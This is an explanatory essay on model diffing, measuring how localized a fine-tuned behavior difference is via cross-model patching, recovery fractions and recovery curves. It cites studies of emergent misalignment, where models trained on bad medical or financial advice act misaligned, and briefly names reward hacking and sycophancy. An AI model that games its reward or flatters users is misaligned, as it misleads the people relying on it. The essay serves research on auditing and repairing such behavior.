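# Measuring how distributed a behavioral difference between two neural networks is

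## What it means for a difference between two models to be local or spread out

Developers train most language models first on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning), for instance so that they follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning usually changes the numbers inside the network but not its structure. The original and fine-tuned models then behave differently, and one can ask which parts of the network are responsible. In some cases a handful of parts seems to account for nearly all of the difference, and copying them from the fine-tuned model into the original makes the original behave like the fine-tuned one. In others the difference depends on thousands of small changes, and no small group of them has much effect alone.

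Whether a difference between two models is local or spread out is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the search for internal differences between two models "model diffing". According to the survey, this search is of practical interest because many worrying behaviors arise during fine-tuning, including reward hacking (earning a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

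Whether a difference is local or spread out matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who wants to explain a learned change can work with either, though an account of eight components is much easier to check than an account of eight hundred. Someone who wants to monitor the change has to know which internal quantities to track, and will miss the behavior if it can also arise by another route. The distinction probably matters most to an engineer who wants to undo the change. If eight components produce an unwanted behavior, she can try restoring the old parameters in those eight and keep the rest of the fine-tuning. That option mostly disappears if the behavior is spread across the whole network. Even a local result may be incomplete. As Barez and colleagues point out, transformers often process the same information redundantly in several places, so a component with a strong effect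 may be a small part of the mechanism. The methods below also need a behavior that somebody can already state and prompts that bring it out. Auditors may have neither, because the changes can be subtle and appear only in rare contexts, as *Diff Mining* (2026) describes.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers at each token position, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. This list is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that, leaving aside some rescaling:

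residual stream after layer 20 = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads in layers 1–20 + outputs of all MLPs in layers 1–20

The embedding is the list of numbers the token starts with. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one with another.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons per layer. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, then adds its own fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the stream. Heads, neurons and whole layers all count as components, meaning parts that a researcher can replace individually.

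Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a network learns during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt. Much of the confusion about where a behavior is located comes from mixing up the two.

At the end, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the model gives it e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability.

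### How fine-tuning changes the numbers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with the responses they want, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that the judges preferred and one that they rejected. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

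Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which numbers training can change, and the resulting difference can be either local or spread out. Developers freeze a weight matrix and train two thin matrices, whose product they add to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A LoRA difference is therefore narrow in one sense by design.

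### Moving parts from one model into the other

Suppose fine-tuning has improved a model's arithmetic. Each model's score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one, averaged over 200 arithmetic problems. The base model scores 2 and the fine-tuned model scores 12, so the behavioral gap is 10. A gap is always defined for one behavior, measured by one score on one set of prompts.

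To find out where the gap comes from, researchers adapted activation patching, a technique for studying a single model. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the same model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from Rome toward Paris, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, instead patched activations from one model into another, giving both the same prompt.

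This is cross-model patching. The source is the model that supplies the activations, and the recipient is the model into which they go. A researcher runs both on the same prompt, replaces the activations of chosen components in the recipient with the source's, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and scores the output. The recovery fraction expresses how much of the gap the transplant closed:

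recovery fraction = (patched score − recipient score) / (source score − recipient score)

If the base model (the recipient) scores 2, the fine-tuned model (the source) scores 12 and the patched model scores 9, the fraction is (9 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.7, so the patch recovered 70% of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the gap. The fraction can also fall outside that range. A patched score of 13 would give 1.1, and a patched score of 1 would give −0.1. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports transplants that moved a base model by more than the whole difference between it and its fine-tuned version, and attributes the overshoot to effects that the hybrid models themselves produce.

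The formula subtracts the unpatched score so that a patch that does nothing scores 0%. Dividing the patched score by the source score would instead give that patch 2/12, or 17%, even though it would give the patch in this example 9/12, or 75%, which is close to 70%.

Copying parts of the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether those parts are enough to produce the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behavior depends on the parts that are replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress, for patching within one model, that the two tests are not equivalent. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the behavior, transplanting one restores it, but knocking out one has no effect because the other still produces it.

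Copying activations also copies the effects of earlier layers. The output of a head in layer 20 depends on what the source computed in layers 1 to 19 and fed into that head, so it can differ between the two models even if the head itself is identical. Weight patching, also known as grafting, avoids this by copying parameters. The hybrid processes the prompt itself, with (say) one neuron's weights from the source and everything else from the recipient. Copying activations and copying weights can therefore give different results for the same head, and both can be correct. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for copying weights because a component whose activations look decisive may only collect or amplify signals from earlier components. They too divide each component's effect by the gap between the two models.

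### Four things "distributed" can mean

People who ask how distributed a difference is may want a count of components. The usual way to get one is to rank the heads or neurons, patch in larger and larger sets of them, and plot the recovery fraction against set size (the recovery curve). The count depends on the size of the unit. Replacing one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B patches one component if we count layers, or 14,336 if we count neurons.

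Counting parameters measures a difference by individual weights rather than by components. Fine-tuning might change a few weights in every neuron, and the difference would then be sparse by parameter count even though it affects every component.

Directions are harder to picture. A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern across all its coordinates, so a change along a single direction can move all 4,096 numbers at once, always in the same proportions. Here the count is of how many independent patterns the difference needs, and effective rank is one way of putting a number on it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports, for example, that replacing the base model's activations along just 16 directions at one layer reached about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. (That is a share of the source's score. The recovery fraction would be lower, because the base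 model already had some of that performance.)

A difference can also be local or spread out in terms of how many layers or token positions it involves. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the hidden states of one layer at a time between a base model and a preference-tuned one. For token positions, the answer may differ between pairs of models. *Represented but misread* found that the states at the positions of the text itself carried none of the difference for the OLMo 2 model family and part of it for the Apertus family.

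These counts can come apart completely for a single pair of models. Imagine three changes to a network with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers:

| Change | Parameters changed | Directions in which the output can move | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-1 update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | up to 16,777,216 | 1 | 1 |
| New values on the diagonal of that matrix | 4,096 | up to 4,096 | 1 |
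| The same vector added to the stream in every layer | up to 131,072 | 1 | 32 |

The rank-1 update changes every parameter in the matrix but moves the output in only one direction. The change to the diagonal can move the output in every direction, even though it touches only about 0.02% of the parameters. Calling either change "local" therefore tells the reader little unless it is clear whether the unit is parameters or directions.

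Trained models show milder versions of the same thing. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that, in one set of fine-tuned models, the update had few dimensions in early layers and more in deeper ones. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) selected a small set of parameters to train. Most were in the lower layers, but the change in the model's predictions was largest in the later ones.

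The parts that changed most may also not be the parts responsible for the difference in behavior. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that the layers with the largest changes were largely not the layers containing the components the task depended on. They scored those components inside the fine-tuned model, so their result concerns that model's performance, not its gap from the base model. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the largest changes caused the difference. The sample report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a position paper on how to explain shifts in behavior, likewise calls a layer-by-layer comparison of representations "correlational" and treats the layer with the largest divergence only as a candidate.

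### Why neuron 500 has to be neuron 500

All these transplants rely on a component in one model having its counterpart at the same position in the other. A toy network shows what goes wrong when the positions don't match. It has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 computes 2x and neuron 2 computes x − 1, with negative values set to zero. The output is 5 × (neuron 1) − (neuron 2), so x = 3 gives 5 × 6 − 2 = 28.

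Swapping the two neurons, each together with its outgoing weight, gives a second network that also outputs 28 here and matches the first on every other input. But copying the activation of neuron 1 (which is 6) from the first network into the second, where neuron 1 has an outgoing weight of −1, lowers the output to −6 + 30 = 24. Copying neuron 1's weights changes the output even more, to 60, because the hybrid then contains the same neuron twice and lacks the other. Both patches have large effects even though the two networks behave identically.

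The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary in real networks too, so separate training runs needn't produce the same one. They mostly don't produce the same neurons either. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained from five different random starting points, and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. Reordering can sometimes fix the mismatch. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the units of one image classifier to match those of another, and could then blend the two sets of weights without raising the loss, the error that training minimizes. If the architectures differ, there may be no one-to-one match to find, because the residual streams can have different lengths. Researchers can train a separate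 network, a crosscoder, to translate both models into a shared set of features, but Barez and colleagues warn that such tools can make features look new when they are not.

Fine-tuning avoids most of this trouble because the new model starts as an exact copy of the old one. Neuron 500 in the new model starts out identical to neuron 500 in the old one, and training then adjusts it step by step. This is why so much of the work compares a base model with its descendants. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) compares seven descendants of one Llama model and can rule out architecture and neuron numbering as explanations for the differences among them.

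Two models that start from the same weights are likely, but not certain, to represent information in the same way. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model generally end up in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, but *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also notes a reported exception in which language models ended up in different basins. Fine-tuning can also slightly rotate the directions in the residual stream that encode the same information. Prakash and colleagues found that activations transplanted from a fine-tuned model worked in the base model, and remarked that the two models could have encoded the information in entirely different subspaces. Researchers can test for a mismatch, for instance by fitting a rotation between the two models' activations and checking whether applying it changes the result.

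## Choosing the behavior score

Once the components of two models are matched, a researcher can create a hybrid model by transplanting components, and then needs to score how far its behavior has moved. The arithmetic example above used the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A researcher could also use the probability of the right answer, count correct answers, compare the models' whole output distributions, have a second network grade the responses, or read what the model writes.

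Adding a constant to the behavior score, or doubling it, doesn't change the recovery fraction, because the change cancels out of the formula. Converting logits to probabilities can change it. The conversion follows an S-shaped curve, so a 2-logit increase can raise the probability a lot at one point on the curve and very little at another. The same patch can therefore close a different share of the gap in probabilities than in logits.

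### The same patch under five scores

Suppose the base model prefers the wrong answer by 6.5 logits (a margin of −6.5) and the fine-tuned model prefers the right one by 3.5, a gap of 10 logits. Patching one component into the base model brings the margin to −2.5, a second brings it to +0.5 and a third to +2.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every prompt has these margins and that the two answers share all the probability. One of the scores below is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For that score, recovery is the share of the base model's original divergence from the fine-tuned model that the patch removes.

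| Components patched | Margin | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | KL divergence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.5 | 40% | 8% | 61% | 62% | 0% |
| 2 | +0.5 | 70% | 64% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | +2.5 | 90% | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% | 100% |

With two components the answer flips, so accuracy is fully recovered while 3 of the 10 logits are still missing. Closing 90% of the gap takes two components when measured by accuracy, log-probability or KL divergence, and three when measured by the other two scores. The first component alone doesn't raise accuracy, even though it moves the margin further than the second does (4 logits against 3). On real prompts the margins vary, so accuracy climbs in smaller steps, but each prompt still counts only when its margin crosses zero.

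### Scores read off a single token

When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It is roughly a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that adds 1 logit to the difference adds about 1 regardless of what else the researcher has patched. The gain in probability depends on the starting probability, and they calculate that an extra 2 logits can add 1 percentage point or 40. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally.

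The logit difference has no upper limit, which is mostly an advantage. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a prediction that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. This takes another 9.22 logits, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01, so a score based on either would miss the components responsible. Whether to count those components depends on the purpose. Nobody reading the output would notice the change, so if the purpose is to describe what users see, counting them makes the behavior look more distributed than it is.

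A more serious problem is that damage to the model can look like recovery. A patch that damages the example's base model so badly that it no longer prefers either answer raises the margin from −6.5 to 0, which scores 65%. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking each answer separately to see whether the right one has gained or the wrong one has only lost. The probability of the right answer is a safer score here, because it stays close to zero in a model this damaged with 100,000 tokens to choose from.

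Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured two other weaknesses of probability in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They patched between prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" within one model, so their results show how much patching depends on the score in that setting, but not how much it would when patching between two models. In GPT-2 XL, they summed the effects of patching MLPs at the last token of the landmark's name and compared the total with that for the middle tokens. The last token's total was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. The choice of score can therefore determine whether the effect looks concentrated at one position or spread almost evenly across the name.

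The second weakness is that probability cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda also patched GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where one attention head is known to work against the right answer. They could detect this head with logit difference and KL divergence, but not with probability. The right answer had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the cutoff for detecting a head was a fall of 0.027. A comparison of two models would have the same problem if the recipient almost never showed the behavior, because components that suppress the behavior would be nearly undetectable.

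Log-probability separates small probabilities well but flattens once the right answer becomes the model's top guess, so in the table it reaches 93% with 3 logits still to go. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which patches one model at a time, reports both logits and probabilities, partly because models often differ in the absolute scale of their logits. If fine-tuning scales up all of a model's logits, part of the gap between the two models is just a change in overall confidence.

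Accuracy is often what people care about in the end, and it is reasonable for confirming a finished result, but it is much worse for finding components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), another single-model study, scored its patches both by the share of the logit difference they removed and by the share of answers they flipped, and argues for using the logit difference. In its model, the right name's logit was about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's on average, so a patch could reduce that difference by 3 and still leave a typical answer unchanged.

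KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, so it measures how closely the hybrid matches the source in all respects. It also penalizes overshooting, which a logit difference would count as extra recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda mention KL divergence as one way to handle heads that work against a behavior. If a researcher patches half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones, a logit difference can show full recovery even though the set is incomplete. However, KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the behavior. If fine-tuning has taught a model both arithmetic and a chattier tone, the components behind the tone count as well, and the difference will usually look more spread out. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, transplanted the stored data that attention reads from earlier tokens between base and fine-tuned models. They used a KL-based score to trace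 the effect token by token, and caution that the score does not necessarily correspond to behavior.

### Scores for whole answers

Many behaviors aren't captured by a single token. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on subjects far from the one it was trained on.

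Two scores measure misalignment. The first compares the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a misaligned and an aligned answer, both written in advance. For the second, the model writes its own answers and another language model grades them for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 70. On ten validation pairs, the first score differed from the base model's by almost the same amount for all three models (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290). When the models wrote their own answers, the finance model gave misaligned answers more often than the other two (34.5% against about 27%). The prewritten answers all came from the medical model, so they may be a poor test of the other two.

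Scoring free writing also showed how much the effect of a patch can vary between models. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the five highest-ranked heads in each model with the base model's. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. The patch thus removed about 41% of the misaligned answers in the medical model and roughly three quarters in the other two. These results are based on only nine prompts with 16 answers each.

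A reward model automates the grading by giving each response a single number. It is a network, usually trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. A cost model scores harmfulness in the same way. Under the usual training method, the difference between two rewards works like a logit, so a lead of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that people would prefer the response, and a lead of 5 to about 99%. Training barely distinguishes between leads larger than that, so differences among very high rewards mean little. The score is continuous and takes little compute, which suits a search through hundreds of components. But it also reflects any biases the reward model learned, possibly toward length or a confident tone, and a hybrid model may produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Zhang and Nanda's comparison covers only probability, logit difference and KL divergence,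 so it doesn't show how reward scores behave under patching.

Judging written answers comes closest to measuring what a user sees, but it is slow, and small samples are noisy. Verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe" also have the same threshold problem as accuracy, because an answer can become much less dangerous without changing category.

### Seventeen heads from a clean model

In a 2026 experiment by one researcher, a multiple-choice score gave a very different result from the written answers. The researcher used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give bad medical advice, then aimed to repair it with parts of the original, clean model. The clean model is therefore the source and the bad one the recipient. The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units, made up of 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices of 2,368 neurons each.

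The researcher first ranked all the units by how much the LoRA adapter had changed their weights and kept the top 200. The researcher then patched these units into the bad model one at a time and measured how far each moved the margin between the safe and unsafe options on multiple-choice medical questions. Units with a much larger effect than the rest were tested again on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch any that moved the margin by damaging the model.

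The last step was a guarded greedy search. The researcher repeatedly added the best remaining unit, rescored the whole set, and kept the unit only if the medical margin improved and the science score stayed within a set limit. The search ended with 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices.

These 17 heads moved the medical margin by 8.0 logits, while 17 random units moved it by 1.5. But the heads also moved the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%, but a purely medical repair should not have changed their margin. The researcher concluded that the margin could not distinguish a real fix from a general shift, and used written answers instead. Seven versions of the model answered 36 medical questions that the search had not used, and a language model judged the shuffled answers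 without being told which version had written them.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 clean heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bad model with an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
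| Bad model with one crosscoder feature edited | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The heads recovered (27 − 3) / (30 − 3) = 89% of the gap in safe answers and all of the gap in unsafe answers, which fell from 29 to 1, the same number as in the clean model. Both figures come from the same 36 answers and differ only in how borderline answers are counted.

Neither rate is precise. The repaired model gave 27 safe answers out of 36, so the 95% interval for its true safe rate is about 59% to 86%. The clean model's interval is about 68% to 92%, so the data cannot show whether the repaired model is worse. The single unsafe answer gives an interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the true unsafe rate.

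The multiple-choice margin would have understated the repair. It was +14.2 for the repaired model and +25.6 for the clean one, even though the repaired model nearly matched the clean one in writing. The margin was also slightly higher for the safety instruction than for the example answers (+12.7 against +11.7), but the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers.

The margin and the written answers disagreed most in the reverse test, which tried to install the bad behavior in the clean model. The researcher averaged each model's activations on medical prompts, subtracted one average from the other, and added the resulting direction to the clean model at layer 15. The multiple-choice margin fell from +25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at +19.9. Judged by the margin, the patch had installed the bad behavior almost completely. But 9 of 15 written answers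 were still safe, compared with 12 for the random direction and 14 for the unmodified clean model. A difference as large as 9 against 12 arises by chance about 43% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and the real and random directions differed by only one unsafe answer. A margin of −0.2 means the model had become indifferent between the two printed options, without a clear preference for the dangerous one.

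The write-up opens with the claim that the repair does not work in reverse, but the reverse test used this direction, not the heads. Nobody copied the 17 heads from the bad model into the clean one, so it is still unknown whether those heads can install the behavior. The write-up lists that transplant as one of two results that would change its conclusion.

The study also compared how much the adapter had modified each unit with how much the unit moved the behavior. The rank correlation was −0.167, so the most-modified units were not the ones that moved the behavior most. This fits what Li and colleagues found for whole layers, but it also undercuts the first step of the search, which used the same ranking to discard 808 units, some of which may have mattered. According to the write-up, the adapter was applied to the MLPs. If so, the heads' own weights had not changed, and their outputs differed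 only because their inputs did, so it is hard to say what a ranking by weight change means for them.

This is exploratory work by one author, who used one random seed, two narrowly fine-tuned models and a language model in place of clinicians, and who asks readers to treat the numbers as worked examples. The author calls the behavior spread out because removing one direction did not eliminate it, but seventeen heads are less than 2% of the units, so someone else could fairly call it local.

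### Dividing by the gap

The recovery fraction becomes unstable when the gap between the two models is small. In one of Loos and Eberle's experiments, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, the base model never did, and the base model with transplanted attention data did so 4.8% of the time, a recovery of 67%. If the fine-tuned model's rate had been one percentage point lower or higher, the recovery would have been 77% or 59%, even though the transplant had the same effect.

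Single prompts are worse, because some have almost no gap and others have a negative one. For example, if three prompts have gaps of 10, 8 and 0.2 logits, and a patch adds 7, 6 and 1 logits, the separate recovery fractions are 70%, 75% and 500%, which average 215%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 14 / 18.2, or 77%. If the last gap were −0.2, meaning that the source scored slightly below the recipient on that prompt, the average of the fractions would drop to −118%, while the ratio of the totals would rise only to 79%.

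Haseeb and Tahir's results contain a milder case. They took three heads that ranked in the top five of all their fine-tuned models, moved them from one model to another, and measured how much of the effect of the receiving model's own heads the transplanted heads reproduced. For sports heads in the medical model, the per-prompt ratios average 1.19, which makes the sports heads look stronger than the medical model's own, but the ratio of the average effects is about 0.96. The average margins were −0.066 with the base model's heads, −0.011 with the sports model's and −0.009 with the medical model's own, which gives 0.055 / 0.057. Haseeb and Tahir excluded prompts with a denominator of 0.01 or smaller, and they treat the raw margins as their main result, which seems wise.

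Averaging the gaps before dividing is usually the safer default, and *A Implies B* (2024) builds its normalized score that way for patching within one model. But averaging first gives more weight to prompts with large gaps, and it can hide a real change. If fine-tuning raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it by a similar amount on the other half, the average gap is near zero even though the models behave very differently. Plotting each prompt's gap before dividing would reveal this.

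### Scores on other tasks

A patch can reduce a bad behavior by making the model incoherent or by making it refuse everything. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) therefore reports incoherence and refusal rates alongside misalignment when it patches between models. Both rates stayed at 0% at every layer, so neither could explain the changes in misalignment. One of Loos and Eberle's twelve tasks was turning English sentences into structured commands. When they gave the fine-tuned models the base model's attention data on this task, 17–41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition. Some of the lost performance therefore came from the model breaking down, which is little evidence of where the skill was.

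Haseeb and Tahir ran several checks on their five-head replacement. Coherent answers became slightly more common after it. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, misalignment rose slightly in the finance and sports models. In the medical model it fell from 38.9% to 33.5%, about a third of the drop that the selected heads produced. When they applied the medical replacement to a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, that model's preference between the prewritten answers hardly changed (from −0.151 to −0.147).

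Checking only one unrelated task may miss units that also affect other behavior. The 17-head study's researcher also searched a single model for the units behind sycophancy, this time by switching units off. The three units with the highest scores were heads in the first layer. All three passed the science check, so a search that checked only science questions would have accepted them. But switching them off individually also cut the model's agreeableness score, normally 99%, to 51%, 57% and 82%.

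The limit on such a check can determine how local the result looks. When the same researcher repeated the medical repair on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the science limit carried over from Qwen rejected nearly every unit, so the search stopped at 5 units and the model barely improved. After 13 attempts to find a better setting, the search reached 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. With no limit, the model scored just as well on the rough automatic test the researcher used to compare settings.

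## Patching ranked components and drawing the recovery curve

A single patch gives a single recovery fraction. A recovery curve shows how many components a gap depends on, and researchers draw it in six steps:

1. Choose the unit (a layer, a head, a neuron) and decide exactly what to copy for each one.
2. Rank all the units on one set of prompts.
3. Copy the top k units from the source into the recipient together.
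4. Score the hybrid on prompts that played no part in the ranking.
5. Repeat for larger values of k.
6. Repeat again with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and plot both curves.

The usual summary of the curve is k90, the smallest k at which recovery reaches 90%. Suppose patching the top k of 1,024 ranked heads recovers 35% of the gap at k = 4, 62% at 8, 88% at 16 and 94% at 32. If the curve never falls as k increases, k90 is between 17 and 32, and a few more runs in that range would find the exact value.

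In many recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B, several attention heads share the weights that produce the "keys" and "values" a head reads from earlier tokens. When Sun and colleagues patch a head, they therefore copy only the weights that belong to that head alone. The shared weights stay as they are in the base model however many heads the researcher patches, so a curve built from such units may level off below 100%. Patching every unit at once shows where the curve ends.

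### Scoring on new prompts

Ranking favors units that happened to score high on the prompts used for it. For example, 1,000 heads might have no real effect, but their single-patch effects on a small set of prompts might scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1% of the gap. The ten highest would then average about 2.7%. If their effects add up, patching all ten would recover about 27% of the gap on those prompts and nothing on new ones.

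Choosing k is also a selection, so a careful design needs a third set of prompts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses one, although it patches between prompts within a single vision-language model. It patches each of the model's 1,152 heads alone on "discovery" pairs of prompts, then patches the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on validation pairs. Finally, it tests the chosen heads once on held-out pairs.

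Held-out prompts can still be very similar to the ones used for the search. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies why Pythia-1B, a small open model, copies the labels in its example answers even when they conflict with the meaning of the text. The study identified three important layers and tested them on four groups of prompts. In the three groups that didn't overlap with the search, patching those layers recovered 95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1% of the effect. But all the prompts used the same eight examples in different orders, so these results are good evidence that the recovery doesn't depend on order, though they offer little evidence that it would hold for other examples.

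### Random sets for comparison

Copying many activations from the source may move the score regardless of which units they come from. Patching a random set of the same size measures this effect. A random draw from the whole network could fail to move the score only because its units are at the wrong depth, so the random set should come from the same layers as the selected units. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* draws a random unselected head from the same layer for each selected head.

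Random sets sometimes recover a small amount. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of heads that make a model follow misleading cues, reports that random sets of 8 heads recovered 2–5% on average and random sets of 16 recovered 3–8%. The highest average in any series of draws was 8% for sets of 8 and 11% for sets of 16. The baseline can therefore rise with k, so a selected set of 16 heads should be compared with random sets of 16.

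Two other controls check whether recovery depends on particular tokens and whether a search through enough heads will always find some that appear to work. For the first, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches the right heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains other tokens. For the second, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selects heads using random activations in place of real ones. Across 32 math word problems, those heads recovered −0.3% of the gap on average. Both studies patch within one model, but either control would work between two.

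### Ranking by change, by effect and by greedy search

The rule that needs the least compute ranks units by how much their activations differ between the two models. It takes only one pass of each model over the prompts, however many units there are. This sometimes works well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* applied a version of the rule to directions. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations along the directions that differed most raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%, while copying them only within a "Fourier plane" that the study had singled out raised it to just 37.3%. But a unit can change a lot without affecting the behavior, as the 17-head study found for changes in weights.

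Ranking by single-patch effect avoids that problem by patching each unit alone and measuring the result. The time this takes depends on the number of units. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sun and colleagues needed about 18 minutes to patch the weights of every head this way and 5.6 days to do the same for every neuron, because the model has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

Greedy search reranks the remaining units after each addition. It picks the best single unit, then the unit that adds most to it, and so on. A unit that duplicates one already in the set adds nothing, so redundant units are left out. This is practical for choosing a short list from a thousand heads, but choosing 20,000 of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons would take nearly 7 billion runs. Held-out scoring also matters even more here, because every step selects units using the same prompts.

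A toy example shows how all three rules can go wrong. A gap depends on four units, A to D. Patching A, B or both closes 60% of it. C and D close the other 40%, but only when patched together. A fifth unit, E, changes more than any other but has no effect on the gap.

| Ranking rule | Order | Recovery as k grows | k90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of change | E, C, D, A, B | 0%, 0%, 40%, 100%, 100% | 4 |
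| Single-patch effect (ties in alphabetical order) | A, B, C, D, E | 60%, 60%, 60%, 100%, 100% | 4 |
| Greedy, stopping when nothing helps | A | 60% | not reached |
| Best possible order | A, C, D, B, E | 60%, 60%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 3 |

The ranking by size of change puts E first. The ranking by single effect puts B second, although B duplicates A and adds nothing once A is patched. The greedy search stops after A because neither C nor D helps without the other.

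### Single effects need not add up

In the toy example, adding up single-patch effects gives the wrong joint recovery for both pairs. Patching A or B alone recovers 60%, and patching them together also recovers 60%, rather than the 120% sum. Patching C or D alone recovers nothing, but patching them together recovers 40%.

Overlap is hard to avoid when copying activations, because they carry the effects of earlier layers. If a neuron in layer 5 influences the behavior through a head in layer 20, patching either one alone may recover 30% of the gap, and patching both may still recover only 30%.

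Units that work only in combination also occur in practice. In one instruction-following task (writing an answer in capital letters), Sun and colleagues found that removing a fairly small set of early-layer neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behavior. Later-layer neurons had more additive effects. Removing a few of the heads that ranked highest in activation patching, mostly in the middle layers, did severe damage, but restoring the same heads in the base model recovered little. Ranking those heads by the damage their removal causes would therefore produce a poor recovery curve.

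### Why k90 is an upper bound

The top k units in a ranking are only one of many possible sets of size k. If patching the top 40 heads recovers 90% of the gap, then 40 heads are enough for that score, those prompts and that kind of patch, but a better-chosen set might need only 10. So k90 can be larger than the smallest sufficient set but never smaller, apart from sampling error. A low k90 is therefore direct evidence that a small set can close the gap, while a high one may only mean that the ranking was poor.

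Testing every set would give a definitive answer, but this is feasible only when the model is divided into a few large units, such as layers. *In-Context Fixation* tested all 560 combinations of three layers from Pythia-1B's 16. By comparison, there are about 5.5 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 heads from 1,024.

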